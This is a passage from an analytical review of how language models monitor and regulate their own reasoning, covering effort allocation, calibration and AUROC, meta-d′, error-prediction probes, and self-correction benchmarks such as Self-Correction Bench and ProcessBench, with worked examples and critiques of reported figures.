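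Choosing between prompts can't fully explain the controller's largest gain. Elenjical and colleagues always had the models choose the most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. A controller that only chooses between two prompts can therefore succeed only on questions the model answers correctly with at least one of them. On CRUXEval-O, Llama got 5.25% right with the plain prompt and 5.12% with the Brown prompt, so choosing between them could get at most 10.37% right. The reported score is 11.25%, so something other than the choice of prompt must have changed between the runs.

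These results also cannot show whether the controller saved any effort, because they don't include the share of questions sent down each path or the number of tokens used. The path names are misleading for Qwen, which kept its default setting of writing a reasoning trace, so even a "fast" answer could involve a lot of reasoning.

### Effort on easy and hard questions

Aggarwal and colleagues measured both accuracy and effort. Their easy set contains 1,327 general questions, such as how long a one-metre rod is in centimetres, and 133 simple mathematics problems. They had a language model write the general questions and kept only those it answered consistently in all eight attempts. The hard set contains 550 puzzles and 60 competition problems. They chose puzzle types on which a small model that reasons at length does better than a much larger one that does not.

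On the easy set, a right answer earns less the longer the model thinks. It earns a full point with no thinking tokens, 0.75 with 250, and nothing with 1,000 or more. On the hard set, only accuracy counts. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two results, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low if either result is low. These four rows come from a test of 33 models:

| Model | Easy set: accuracy | Easy set: thinking tokens | Hard set: accuracy | Hard set: tokens | Combined score |
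|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 95.9 | 0 | 14.0 | 2,223 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 98.1 | 1,588 | 47.7 | 13,858 | 24.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1 | 154 | 57.9 | 4,968 | 68.3 |
| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 65.0 | 6,273 | 71.1 |

These models have nearly the same accuracy on the easy set but use vastly different amounts of effort. Qwen gets almost the same combined score with thinking on, when it wastes effort on easy questions, as with thinking off, when it fails the hard ones. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that newer ones have since overtaken, had the best combined score.

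However, the scores depend on the size of the penalty. If an easy answer lost all credit only after 5,000 tokens, Qwen's combined score with thinking on would rise from 24 to roughly 56, with no change in its behaviour. A user who pays for each token could reasonably rank the models differently from one who cares only about accuracy.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a router, a separate model that decides whether each question needs thinking. Averaged over several Qwen3 models, it raised the combined score from 24.3 to 46.9. Perfect routing, with thinking off for the easy set and on for the hard set, would have scored 61.2. This comparison is more informative than the one for Elenjical and colleagues' controller because it includes token counts, perfect routing and both fixed policies (always thinking and never thinking).

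Telling the Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their thinking on easy questions by 23% without reducing accuracy, and lowered accuracy on the hard set by only about one point. A prompt can therefore improve how a model uses effort without changing its accuracy on easy questions, and a benchmark that recorded only right answers would not show that improvement.

A model can adjust its effort without monitoring itself well. When Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, models wrote about 42 more thinking tokens per option. They also wrote longer reasoning for questions with numerical answers, even when the answers were simple facts. Because hard questions tend to contain more numbers and detail, a model that relies on such cues may often put more effort into them without judging how likely it is to be right.

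Bigger models may also adjust their effort differently. In *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark of matching maps to street-level photographs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer reasoning for harder items, while two 8B models that the researchers had trained on the task wrote about the same amount regardless of difficulty. But training can teach a model to vary its effort. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), a model that had learned to choose when to think skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems and thought more often on AIME.

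Spending more effort on harder questions doesn't always help, either. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the length of a model's reasoning matters mainly on questions it can solve some of the time. On the hardest questions, the model fails whether it reasons briefly or at length. Good control therefore includes giving up on those questions, which doesn't lower a model's score on a benchmark that gives each question its own budget.

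In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned the benchmark into an exam in which giving up on a problem can be useful. A model is given 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems at once, with the points for each, and one budget of reasoning tokens for all of them. It can answer in any order and skip problems. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two larger ones, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

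The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given. In exams with 20 problems, the correlation between a problem's position and the effort it received was −0.48, so later problems tended to get less. The correlation between a problem's point value and effort was only 0.11. In one set of ten-problem exams, the models spent an average of 32% of their reasoning on problems that they had failed even when given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens.

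Harder problems received more tokens, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 with 5 problems to 0.11 with 20. Fan and colleagues infer that the models keep going once they are stuck in a problem, rather than deciding in advance that it deserves more effort. This can lower scores. The DeepSeek models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest problems came first and carried the fewest points than on the same exams in the opposite order.

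Prompting the models to plan their budget helped only partly. In a 20-problem exam, the prompt raised the share of problems that received serious work from 40% to 54% across the five open models. But the models spread their effort more evenly without giving priority to problems worth more points, and the correlation between points and effort fell from 0.16 to 0.08. An evaluator who looked only for signs of planning in the text could easily mistake this for better regulation.

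Fan and colleagues repeated the exam with questions from CRUXEval-O, one of the benchmarks that Elenjical and colleagues used. The models again followed the printed order almost exactly and ignored the points. Given 3,000 tokens for 20 questions, they did serious work on fewer than a quarter of them. Elenjical and colleagues could not have detected this weakness with the same benchmark, because they gave each question a separate limit of 2,048 tokens, so tokens used on one question did not reduce the number left for the next.

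## Studies that compare confidence with correctness

Accuracy and effort are only indirect evidence of monitoring. Researchers can test monitoring more directly by asking a model how sure it is of each answer and checking whether its confidence matches the results. But a model can look good at monitoring just because it does well at the task.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

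ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, N is the total, and 0 is a perfect score.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which Zhou and colleagues used for a predictor outside the model. Here the predictor is the model's own confidence. To draw the ROC curve, an evaluator accepts only answers above some confidence threshold, and plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

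AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Two imaginary models show how far the measures can diverge:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with 90% confidence | 100, of which 90 are right | 50, of which 42 are right |
| Answers with 50% confidence | None | 50, of which 18 are right |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Model B is right on 84% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and 36% of those it gives with 50% confidence. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 6 and 14 points, which average 10. Of B's 60 right answers, 42 (70%) have high confidence, and of its 40 wrong answers, 32 (80%) have low confidence. A random right answer therefore has higher confidence than a random wrong one 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). They tie 38% of the time, and ties count half, so B's AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. Model A's answers all have the same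 confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A looks better calibrated, but only B's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. An evaluator could repair B's calibration by reading "90%" as 84% and "50%" as 36%, without changing its AUROC. Relabeling A's confidence levels in this way would not help. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar pair of models to argue that ranking models by calibration error can favor the wrong one.

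Better monitoring doesn't make B the better model overall. If a user sent B's 50 doubtful answers to an expert, the expert could catch 32 of its 40 errors, leaving 8. If the user instead sent a random half of A's answers, the expert would catch only about half of A's errors, but only about 5 would remain.

### Separating sensitivity from skill

AUROC still depends partly on how good a model is at the task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains why. Suppose that on each two-choice question the model gets one piece of evidence, a number that tends to be low when option 1 is right and high when option 2 is right. The numbers for each kind of question follow a normal curve, and the two curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures skill at the task:

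d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model chooses option 2 when it is right, F is how often it chooses option 2 when it is wrong, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is about 2.

An ideal monitor would be more confident the further its evidence lay from the cut-off between the two answers. Its AUROC would still be only about 0.66 with a d′ of 1 (69% accuracy), compared with 0.80 with a d′ of 2 (84% accuracy). A model could therefore raise its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.80 by learning the subject, without getting any better at judging its own evidence.

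Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal monitor would need in order to produce the confidence ratings they observed. They then divide it by the actual d′:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence behind the answers. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the ratio is 0.5, and the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal monitor whose d′ is 1. The ratio can exceed 1 when confidence draws on information that the answers did not use. For example, a model might answer 18 to the date question and account for leap years only when it rates its confidence.

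In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to LLMs in a framework they called DMC. They argue that ordinary calibration measures make models look more metacognitive on easy tasks. For example, a model that always gives its confidence as 95% monitors nothing, but its calibration error is 0.05 if it gets 90% of the questions right and 0.35 if it gets 60% right.

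They took eight datasets on mathematics, commonsense and general facts, symbolic puzzles, medicine and business ethics. To make two-choice questions, they paired each correct option with each wrong one and repeated each pair in the opposite order. They sorted the models' confidence into a few levels and calculated d′ from the answers. They then searched for the value, d*, at which an ideal monitor would best reproduce the ratings. Their score is d*/d′, which is very close to the M-ratio.

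The table gives average scores for three ways of obtaining a model's confidence. In the first, the model states its confidence. In the second, the model also proposes several candidate answers. In the third, the researchers sample several responses and measure how consistent they are.

| Model | Stated confidence | With candidate answers | Consistency of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
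| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 scored highest with each method, but the choice of method affected the score as much as the choice of model. When GPT-4 simply stated its confidence, it scored slightly lower on this measure of monitoring than the much weaker LLaMA2 did with repeated sampling.

Wang and colleagues tried to show that DMC removes the influence of task skill by comparing how much different measures varied across the eight datasets for GPT-3.5. When the model simply stated its confidence, the standard deviation was 73% of the mean for AUROC and 63% for calibration error, but only about 1% for DMC. This stability is weak evidence that DMC removes the influence of skill, because a measure that always gave the same number would be perfectly stable.

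The figures are also odd. If AUROC is between 0.5 and 1 on all eight datasets, its standard deviation cannot exceed about 38% of its mean. A standard deviation of 73% of the mean would require confidence to be much higher on wrong answers than on right ones in some datasets, unless the researchers rescaled the measure. The DMC scores look too stable, because chance alone would typically shift the estimate of d′ by about 5%, even with 1,000 independent questions and 84% accuracy. The argument for separating skill from monitoring is sound, but this experiment doesn't establish that DMC separates them.

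### Better answers without better monitoring

For *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha and colleagues ran five experiments on 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better, but they were not reliably more sensitive to their own errors, and in some series the smallest models were the most sensitive. These results conflict with DMC's ranking, which suggests that stronger models monitor themselves better.

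Sha and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' long, deterministic reasoning traces, which improve performance but interfere with self-evaluation. A plausible mechanism is that once a model has written a long argument for an answer, the answer looks almost certain whether or not the argument is sound. When Sha and colleagues trained small models on large models' traces, the small models also became less sensitive.

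A better reasoner's remaining errors may also be subtler and harder for any monitor to detect, so the lower sensitivity does not necessarily mean that monitoring got worse. The tasks were narrow, since they all involved manipulating digits, according to Liu and colleagues. Still, the result is a counterexample to the assumption that a higher reasoning score brings better monitoring.

Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions from TriviaQA. Each model's confidence was the probability it gave to the words of its answer. Gemma 2 had the highest accuracy (62.7%) but the lowest AUROC (0.760), while the base version of Llama 3 had the lowest accuracy (47.8%) but the highest AUROC (0.847). Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy by 26 points and Gemma's by 17.

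A rising AUROC can have more than one cause. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to answer 1,500 MMLU questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Cacioli then looked at the questions each older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.

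| | Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors by the older model | 321 | 80 |
| Share the newer model got right | 82.6% | 35.0% |
| Change in confidence on those still wrong | −2.7 | −7.9 |

Gemma 4 mostly stopped making the errors that had lowered its predecessor's AUROC, but its average confidence in the new errors it made was still 90.8. Opus 4.5 repeated more of its predecessor's errors but was less confident in them, which looks more like better monitoring. An evaluator who compared only the AUROCs would have credited both models with the same kind of progress.

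### Whether sensitivity carries over between subjects

Cacioli's atlas was also designed to test whether confidence is equally informative in different subjects. It divides the MMLU questions into six groups of 250.

| Group | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
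| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The models' confidence was most informative on applied subjects such as law and accounting. The difference was statistically reliable against every other group except factual recall, and no other differences between groups were reliable. Question difficulty does not easily explain the order, because the models were least accurate on the applied subjects and most accurate on the humanities.

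The AUROC for confidence was at least as high on the factual group as on formal reasoning. This suggests that recall questions can test monitoring, since confidence on the factual group would otherwise have been close to useless. The finding fits Joseph Hart's results with people.

The results are much less informative about individual models. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves, models' overall AUROCs in the two halves correlated strongly (0.87), so some models do seem to be better monitors than others on this test. But a model's pattern of strengths across the six groups was not consistent between halves, with a correlation of only about 0.16. The typical model made just 20 errors in a group, too few for a precise AUROC. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on science. That gap is too large to be noise, but the atlas would rarely detect such a gap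 in other models.

The groups may not correspond to separate monitoring abilities either. Models with a high AUROC in one subject were only slightly more likely to have a high AUROC in another (a correlation of 0.17), whether or not the two subjects were in the same group. A weakness in science may be more general, since it also appeared in Cacioli's TriviaQA experiment, which used different questions and a different measure of confidence. In that experiment, confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models.

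### Self-knowledge or visible difficulty

On questions that Opus 4.1 got wrong, Opus 4.5 was 7.9 points less confident than Opus 4.1 when it repeated the error and 7.8 points less confident when it answered correctly. If Opus 4.5 had learned to detect its own mistakes, its confidence should have fallen more on the repeated errors. The nearly equal falls suggest that it had learned to recognise hard questions.

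Recognising hard questions is useful and can produce a good AUROC, but an outside observer could recognise them without access to the model's thinking. People use superficial cues too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were more confident that they would remember words printed in a larger font.

One way to separate self-regulation from recall and comprehension is to compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time.

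This tie is weak evidence because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "correct" would have done about as well as either model. Stronger evidence comes from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which Xiao and colleagues trained on the past successes and failures of eight models. On MMLU, its AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence. It also beat predictors trained only on the record of the model in question, by 0.041 on average.

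The records of seven other models would have been little help if each model's errors were mostly unique to it. But the outside predictor had the advantage of eight times as many training examples as each single-model predictor, and it was given the answers, so it could sometimes detect errors using its own knowledge of the subject. The experiment shows that an outside predictor can predict errors better than a model's own confidence does, but it doesn't show whether the model also has private information.

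Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for that private information directly. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read those of a different model processing the same question. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

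A model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly on the full test sets. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a sign that one would fail usually applied to the other too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A small advantage appeared on all three factual datasets, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, but there was still no advantage on mathematics.

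These results count against the view that recall questions are too basic to involve metacognition, because the evidence of self-knowledge appeared on recall questions. This is probably because models differ in which facts they have stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem than on the model. But the probes show only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

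A model's stated confidence can leave out information the model has. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes on a forecasting model's activations gave better-calibrated probabilities than those the model stated.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* attributes the model's overconfidence more to a failure of self-report than to a failure of self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) gives a cruder example, a classifier that counted features such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" in the text a model wrote while judging its confidence. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier predicted correctness at least as well as the model's own confidence score.

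Some evidence points towards more self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps to predict its behaviour better than an explanation by a model from another family that gave the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. But a model can know what it tends to do without knowing whether it is right. For example, it could correctly predict that it will answer 18 to the date question without suspecting that 18 is wrong.

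### How the measurement affects the result

DMC's scores for GPT-3.5 nearly doubled when the researchers measured the consistency of its answers instead of asking for its confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) lists such differences in method as one reason findings about LLM confidence conflict. Even the rating scale can affect results. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai in which more than 75% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 consistently gave better results. Yet most benchmarks of stated confidence use a single prompt, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026).

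*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that across 12 models and 38 tasks, models' ratings of their own ability and of the effort a task required predicted correctness better than their confidence did. Effort ratings could easily reflect the visible difficulty of the question, so this result does not show that they draw on more self-knowledge than confidence ratings do.

Stated confidence may also measure a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions but predicted correctness hardly better than chance.

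A good result in one format is therefore weak evidence of a good result in another. Cacioli compared the atlas with a test in which 20 of the same models had to keep or withdraw each answer. The rank correlation between the models' AUROCs on the two tests was 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, but its confidence ratings in the atlas had a respectable AUROC of 0.769. The two tests also used different questions, so the disagreement may be due to the questions, the format or both.

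Simple processing errors can be just as important. In the first version of the atlas, GPT-oss-120B seemed to have almost no sensitivity, with an AUROC of 0.530. The software had recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find a number in the response, which happened on 980 of 1,500 questions. Without those values the AUROC was 0.800, although the remaining questions were not a random sample. Errors in marking the answers can distort results in a similar way. Cacioli's TriviaQA paper originally reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but its automatic marker had rejected many correct answers because they were long. The pattern no longer held after the marking was corrected.

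Meta-d′ requires a choice between two options, which an open-ended question does not offer. Cacioli explains that if researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table, and the ratio comes out near 1 however good or bad the monitoring is. Cacioli published such ratios in an earlier version and later withdrew them. The standard model also assumes that the two curves have equal width. When Cacioli compared the spread of confidence for right and wrong answers, the ratio of the two spreads ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 across the four models.

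Cacioli's replacement measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence ratings remove:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is how much seeing it reduces that uncertainty. The score would be 0 for Model A and about 0.19 for Model B. The score works for open-ended questions and assumes no particular curves. It does not remove the influence of task skill the way the M-ratio is meant to, and it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC did.

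None of these measures tests control, which is whether a model acts on its confidence. Model B's AUROC over its 100 answers would be 0.75 whether it gave the user all of them, including 40 wrong ones, or withheld the 50 it doubted, so that the user saw only 8 wrong ones. Liu and colleagues report that even when models have information that predicts their success, they often don't act on it.

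## Experiments on finding and correcting errors

In a correction experiment, the model reviews an answer and may change it, so the result depends on control as well as monitoring. Researchers usually report how much accuracy changes after the review, which mixes four abilities. For the date question, they are:

- noticing that the answer 18 is wrong
- locating the faulty step, the assumption that February 2028 has 28 days
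- repairing the answer by changing it to 19
- leaving correct work alone, which means keeping 19 if that was the first answer

A model may have some of these abilities without the others. It could detect that 18 is wrong because counting back 18 days from 10 March gives 21 February, but fail to identify which step was wrong. It could also correct the answer without detecting the error, by ignoring its first attempt and solving the problem again.

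The result also depends on where the error came from. A researcher who plants an error can choose a question the model is able to answer, whereas a model's own errors tend to be on questions that are hard for it. The instructions affect the result too. If they state that the solution contains a mistake, the model no longer has to detect one, and it may change a correct answer because of that statement.

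### The same skill can produce different gains

Suppose a reviewer repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 7.5% of right ones. The effect on accuracy depends heavily on how many answers were right to begin with:

| | 80 of 100 right at first | 40 of 100 right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 8 of 20 | 24 of 60 |
| Right answers spoiled | 6 of 80 | 3 of 40 |
| Right after the review | 82 | 61 |
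| Gain | 2 | 21 |

If a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled, then:

gain = r(1 − a) − sa

The gain is zero when a = r/(r + s), which is about 84% for this reviewer. If 95 of 100 answers were right at first, the reviewer would repair two errors and spoil about seven right answers, lowering the score to about 90.

The reviewer's skill was the same throughout, but someone who saw only the gains might conclude that reflection helps on hard tasks and hurts on easy ones. In practice, r and s also vary between benchmarks, since errors on hard questions are often harder to repair. Evaluators therefore need to report r, s and the initial accuracy.

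### Correction with and without the answer key

In 2023 several papers reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of the best-known gains depended on an answer key, which a user would not normally have. The earlier researchers had checked each answer against the key and stopped the review as soon as the model was right.

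Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. They then removed the key, so the model had to decide whether to keep or revise each answer without outside feedback on whether it was right. They called this intrinsic self-correction. The table gives accuracy before the review and after up to two rounds.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Reviewed with the key | Reviewed without the key |
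|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With the answer key, the model reviewed only its wrong answers, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one and did not have to notice that it had made an error. This condition therefore tests only whether the model can correct an error, which may include finding where the error is.

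This measure overstates even the ability to repair errors. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so someone who knew that their first choice was wrong could repair half of their errors on average by guessing twice among the other four. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better, repairing 57% of its errors, and GPT-4 repaired only 19%.

Without the answer key, every score fell. Some drops were tiny, such as GPT-3.5's drop of one question out of 100 on HotpotQA, but others were far too large to be due to chance. GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.8 to 38.1 after one round of self-correction, so the model must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also corrected some wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct, which is a failure to notice errors.

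The instructions may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. In their printed examples, Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. But accuracy also fell for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, which were given a more neutral prompt saying the answer might be right or wrong. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 62.0% to 36.5%.

The prompt's wording had no consistent effect either. After one round, Llama 2 scored 58.0 on GSM8K with a prompt that only asked it to verify its answer and explain, compared with 43.5 with the neutral prompt. On CommonsenseQA, however, it scored 24.0 with the verification prompt and 37.5 with the neutral one.

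High initial accuracy explains some of the results. On GSM8K, only nine of GPT-4's 200 initial answers were wrong, and the reviewer in the example above would have lowered its score from 95.5 to about 90. GPT-4 scored 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two, so it may have been a passable reviewer with very few errors to correct. High initial accuracy does not explain Llama 2's results, because the same reviewer would have raised its score from 62.0 to about 73.

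Huang and colleagues also showed that a review can raise accuracy without any correction. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, but taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

In another test, the model had to write text that included 20 to 30 given concepts. Earlier researchers had reported that having the model review its text raised coverage from 44% to 67%. That gain came at least partly from better instructions, because their first prompt had not made clear that every concept was required. When Huang and colleagues stated this at the start, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and reviewing it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

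The models in these experiments are now outdated, but the results are still useful for designing new experiments. They show that an improvement after a review may come from the answer key, extra attempts or a clearer prompt rather than from self-correction.

### Measuring repairs and spoiled answers separately

Results on the CorrectBench benchmark are more favourable to correction. Tie and colleagues compared methods that use only the model with methods that add outside help, such as web search. In chain-of-verification (CoVe), a method without outside help, the model drafts an answer, generates questions to check it, and revises. CoVe raised the tested models' average accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4% on GPQA's science questions and from 86.5% to 92.2% on GSM8K.

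Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction helps most on complex tasks. But the models had about six times as many errors to correct on GPQA as on GSM8K, so we would expect a larger gain on GPQA even if they were equally good at correcting errors on both.

The GPQA baseline is also suspiciously low. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet the models averaged 18.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.5%. If Tie and colleagues kept the usual options, many first answers probably failed for some reason other than scientific mistakes, such as an unusable format. A second attempt could fix such failures even if the models were no better at judging their answers.

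A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative because it separates the two rates. Tie and colleagues sorted different models' answers to questions from GPQA, HotpotQA and AQUA (a mathematics benchmark) into wrong and right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reviewed both groups using either CoVe or RARR, a method that looks up evidence and edits the answer to fit it. The last column uses the formula above.

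| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Initial accuracy above which reviewing does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 40.8% | 7.5% | 84% |
| RARR | 47.1% | 4.5% | 91% |

The spoiling rate measures only the ability to leave correct work alone. The repair rate combines noticing, locating and repairing an error, so a low rate could come from a failure at any of these steps. CoVe's repair rate ranged from 31.6% on GPQA to 52.1% on HotpotQA, while its spoiling rate hardly varied.

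These rates may not measure self-correction, however. If many of the wrong answers came from weaker models, Claude could have corrected them just by using knowledge those models lacked. It might do much worse at correcting its own errors.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) directly tests whether it matters who seems to have made an error. Each item pairs a question with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In one condition, the user's message includes the wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, Tsui inserts the same text at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The model succeeds if it ends with the right answer.

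The table shows average success rates for 14 open models not using extended reasoning. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Type of item | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K problems with a planted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
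| Harder problems with a mistake by some LLM | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarises the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's reply / success with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. The average was 0.645. For Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM8K problems, it was 0.97, because the success rate fell from 65.2% to 1.9% when the error was in the model's own reply.

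This design nearly isolates the ability to notice errors. The models could produce the right answers when the errors were in the user's message, so lack of knowledge cannot explain most of their failures to start a correction in the other condition.

The reason may be where the error appears in the conversation rather than whose error it is. A model responding to an error in the user's message starts a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch. If the error is in its own reply, the answer already looks finished and the obvious next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the error's position, so the results do not show that models are biased in favour of their own work.

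Tsui also had to plant the errors to make the comparison fair, and this makes repair look easier than it is. In a further test, Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then put each one in a user's message to the model that had made it. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the planted GSM8K mistakes in the user's message, but from only about 10% of its own mistakes on another set of mathematics problems.

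So a typical natural error may persist because the model cannot solve the problem at all. The 4% to 11% is a minimum for the share of errors the model could have caught, since it might have caught more if they had been presented differently.

Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model leaves correct work alone. This is a serious gap for the "Wait" result, because adding "Wait" to every answer is control without monitoring.

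Suppose a model gets 92 of 100 GSM8K problems right, and "Wait" leads it to correct 79.6% of its own errors, the same rate as for planted errors. It would then correct about six answers. Accuracy would still fall if "Wait" also led it to change more than 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. At a correction rate of 10%, which is more realistic for a small model's own errors, changing even 1% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel the gain.

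### Finding the faulty step

A model that reaches the right final answer may have solved the problem again without finding the mistake, so some researchers ask it to locate the mistake. Tyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLMs could correct reasoning errors when told where they were, but were poor at finding them. This suggests that locating errors was the weaker ability in the models of the time.

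ProcessBench, one of the benchmarks Tsui used as a source of natural errors, tests whether a model can locate errors in mathematical solutions. The model reads a step-by-step solution written by an LLM and must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Human experts labeled the right answer for each solution. The test covers noticing errors, locating them and leaving correct work alone, but the model never has to correct a solution.

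The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so false alarms lower it. A model that approves everything gets all the flawless solutions right and all the flawed ones wrong, so it scores 0.

However, most models taking the test are checking someone else's work, so a high score shows skill at reviewing mathematics. The Self-Correction Bench results give reason to doubt that a model will apply this skill to its own reply. Tsui found the same gap on problems from Tyen and colleagues' collection. On a task that involved tracking objects as people swapped them, Qwen3-14B recovered from 99.6% of errors in the user's message and 9.6% of errors in its own reply.

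An evaluator could combine the two designs by having a model solve a problem and then identify the first wrong step in its own solution, or answer "none". Giving the same solutions to a second model and comparing the results would show whether the first model judges its own work better or worse than another model does.

### Models trained to reason at length

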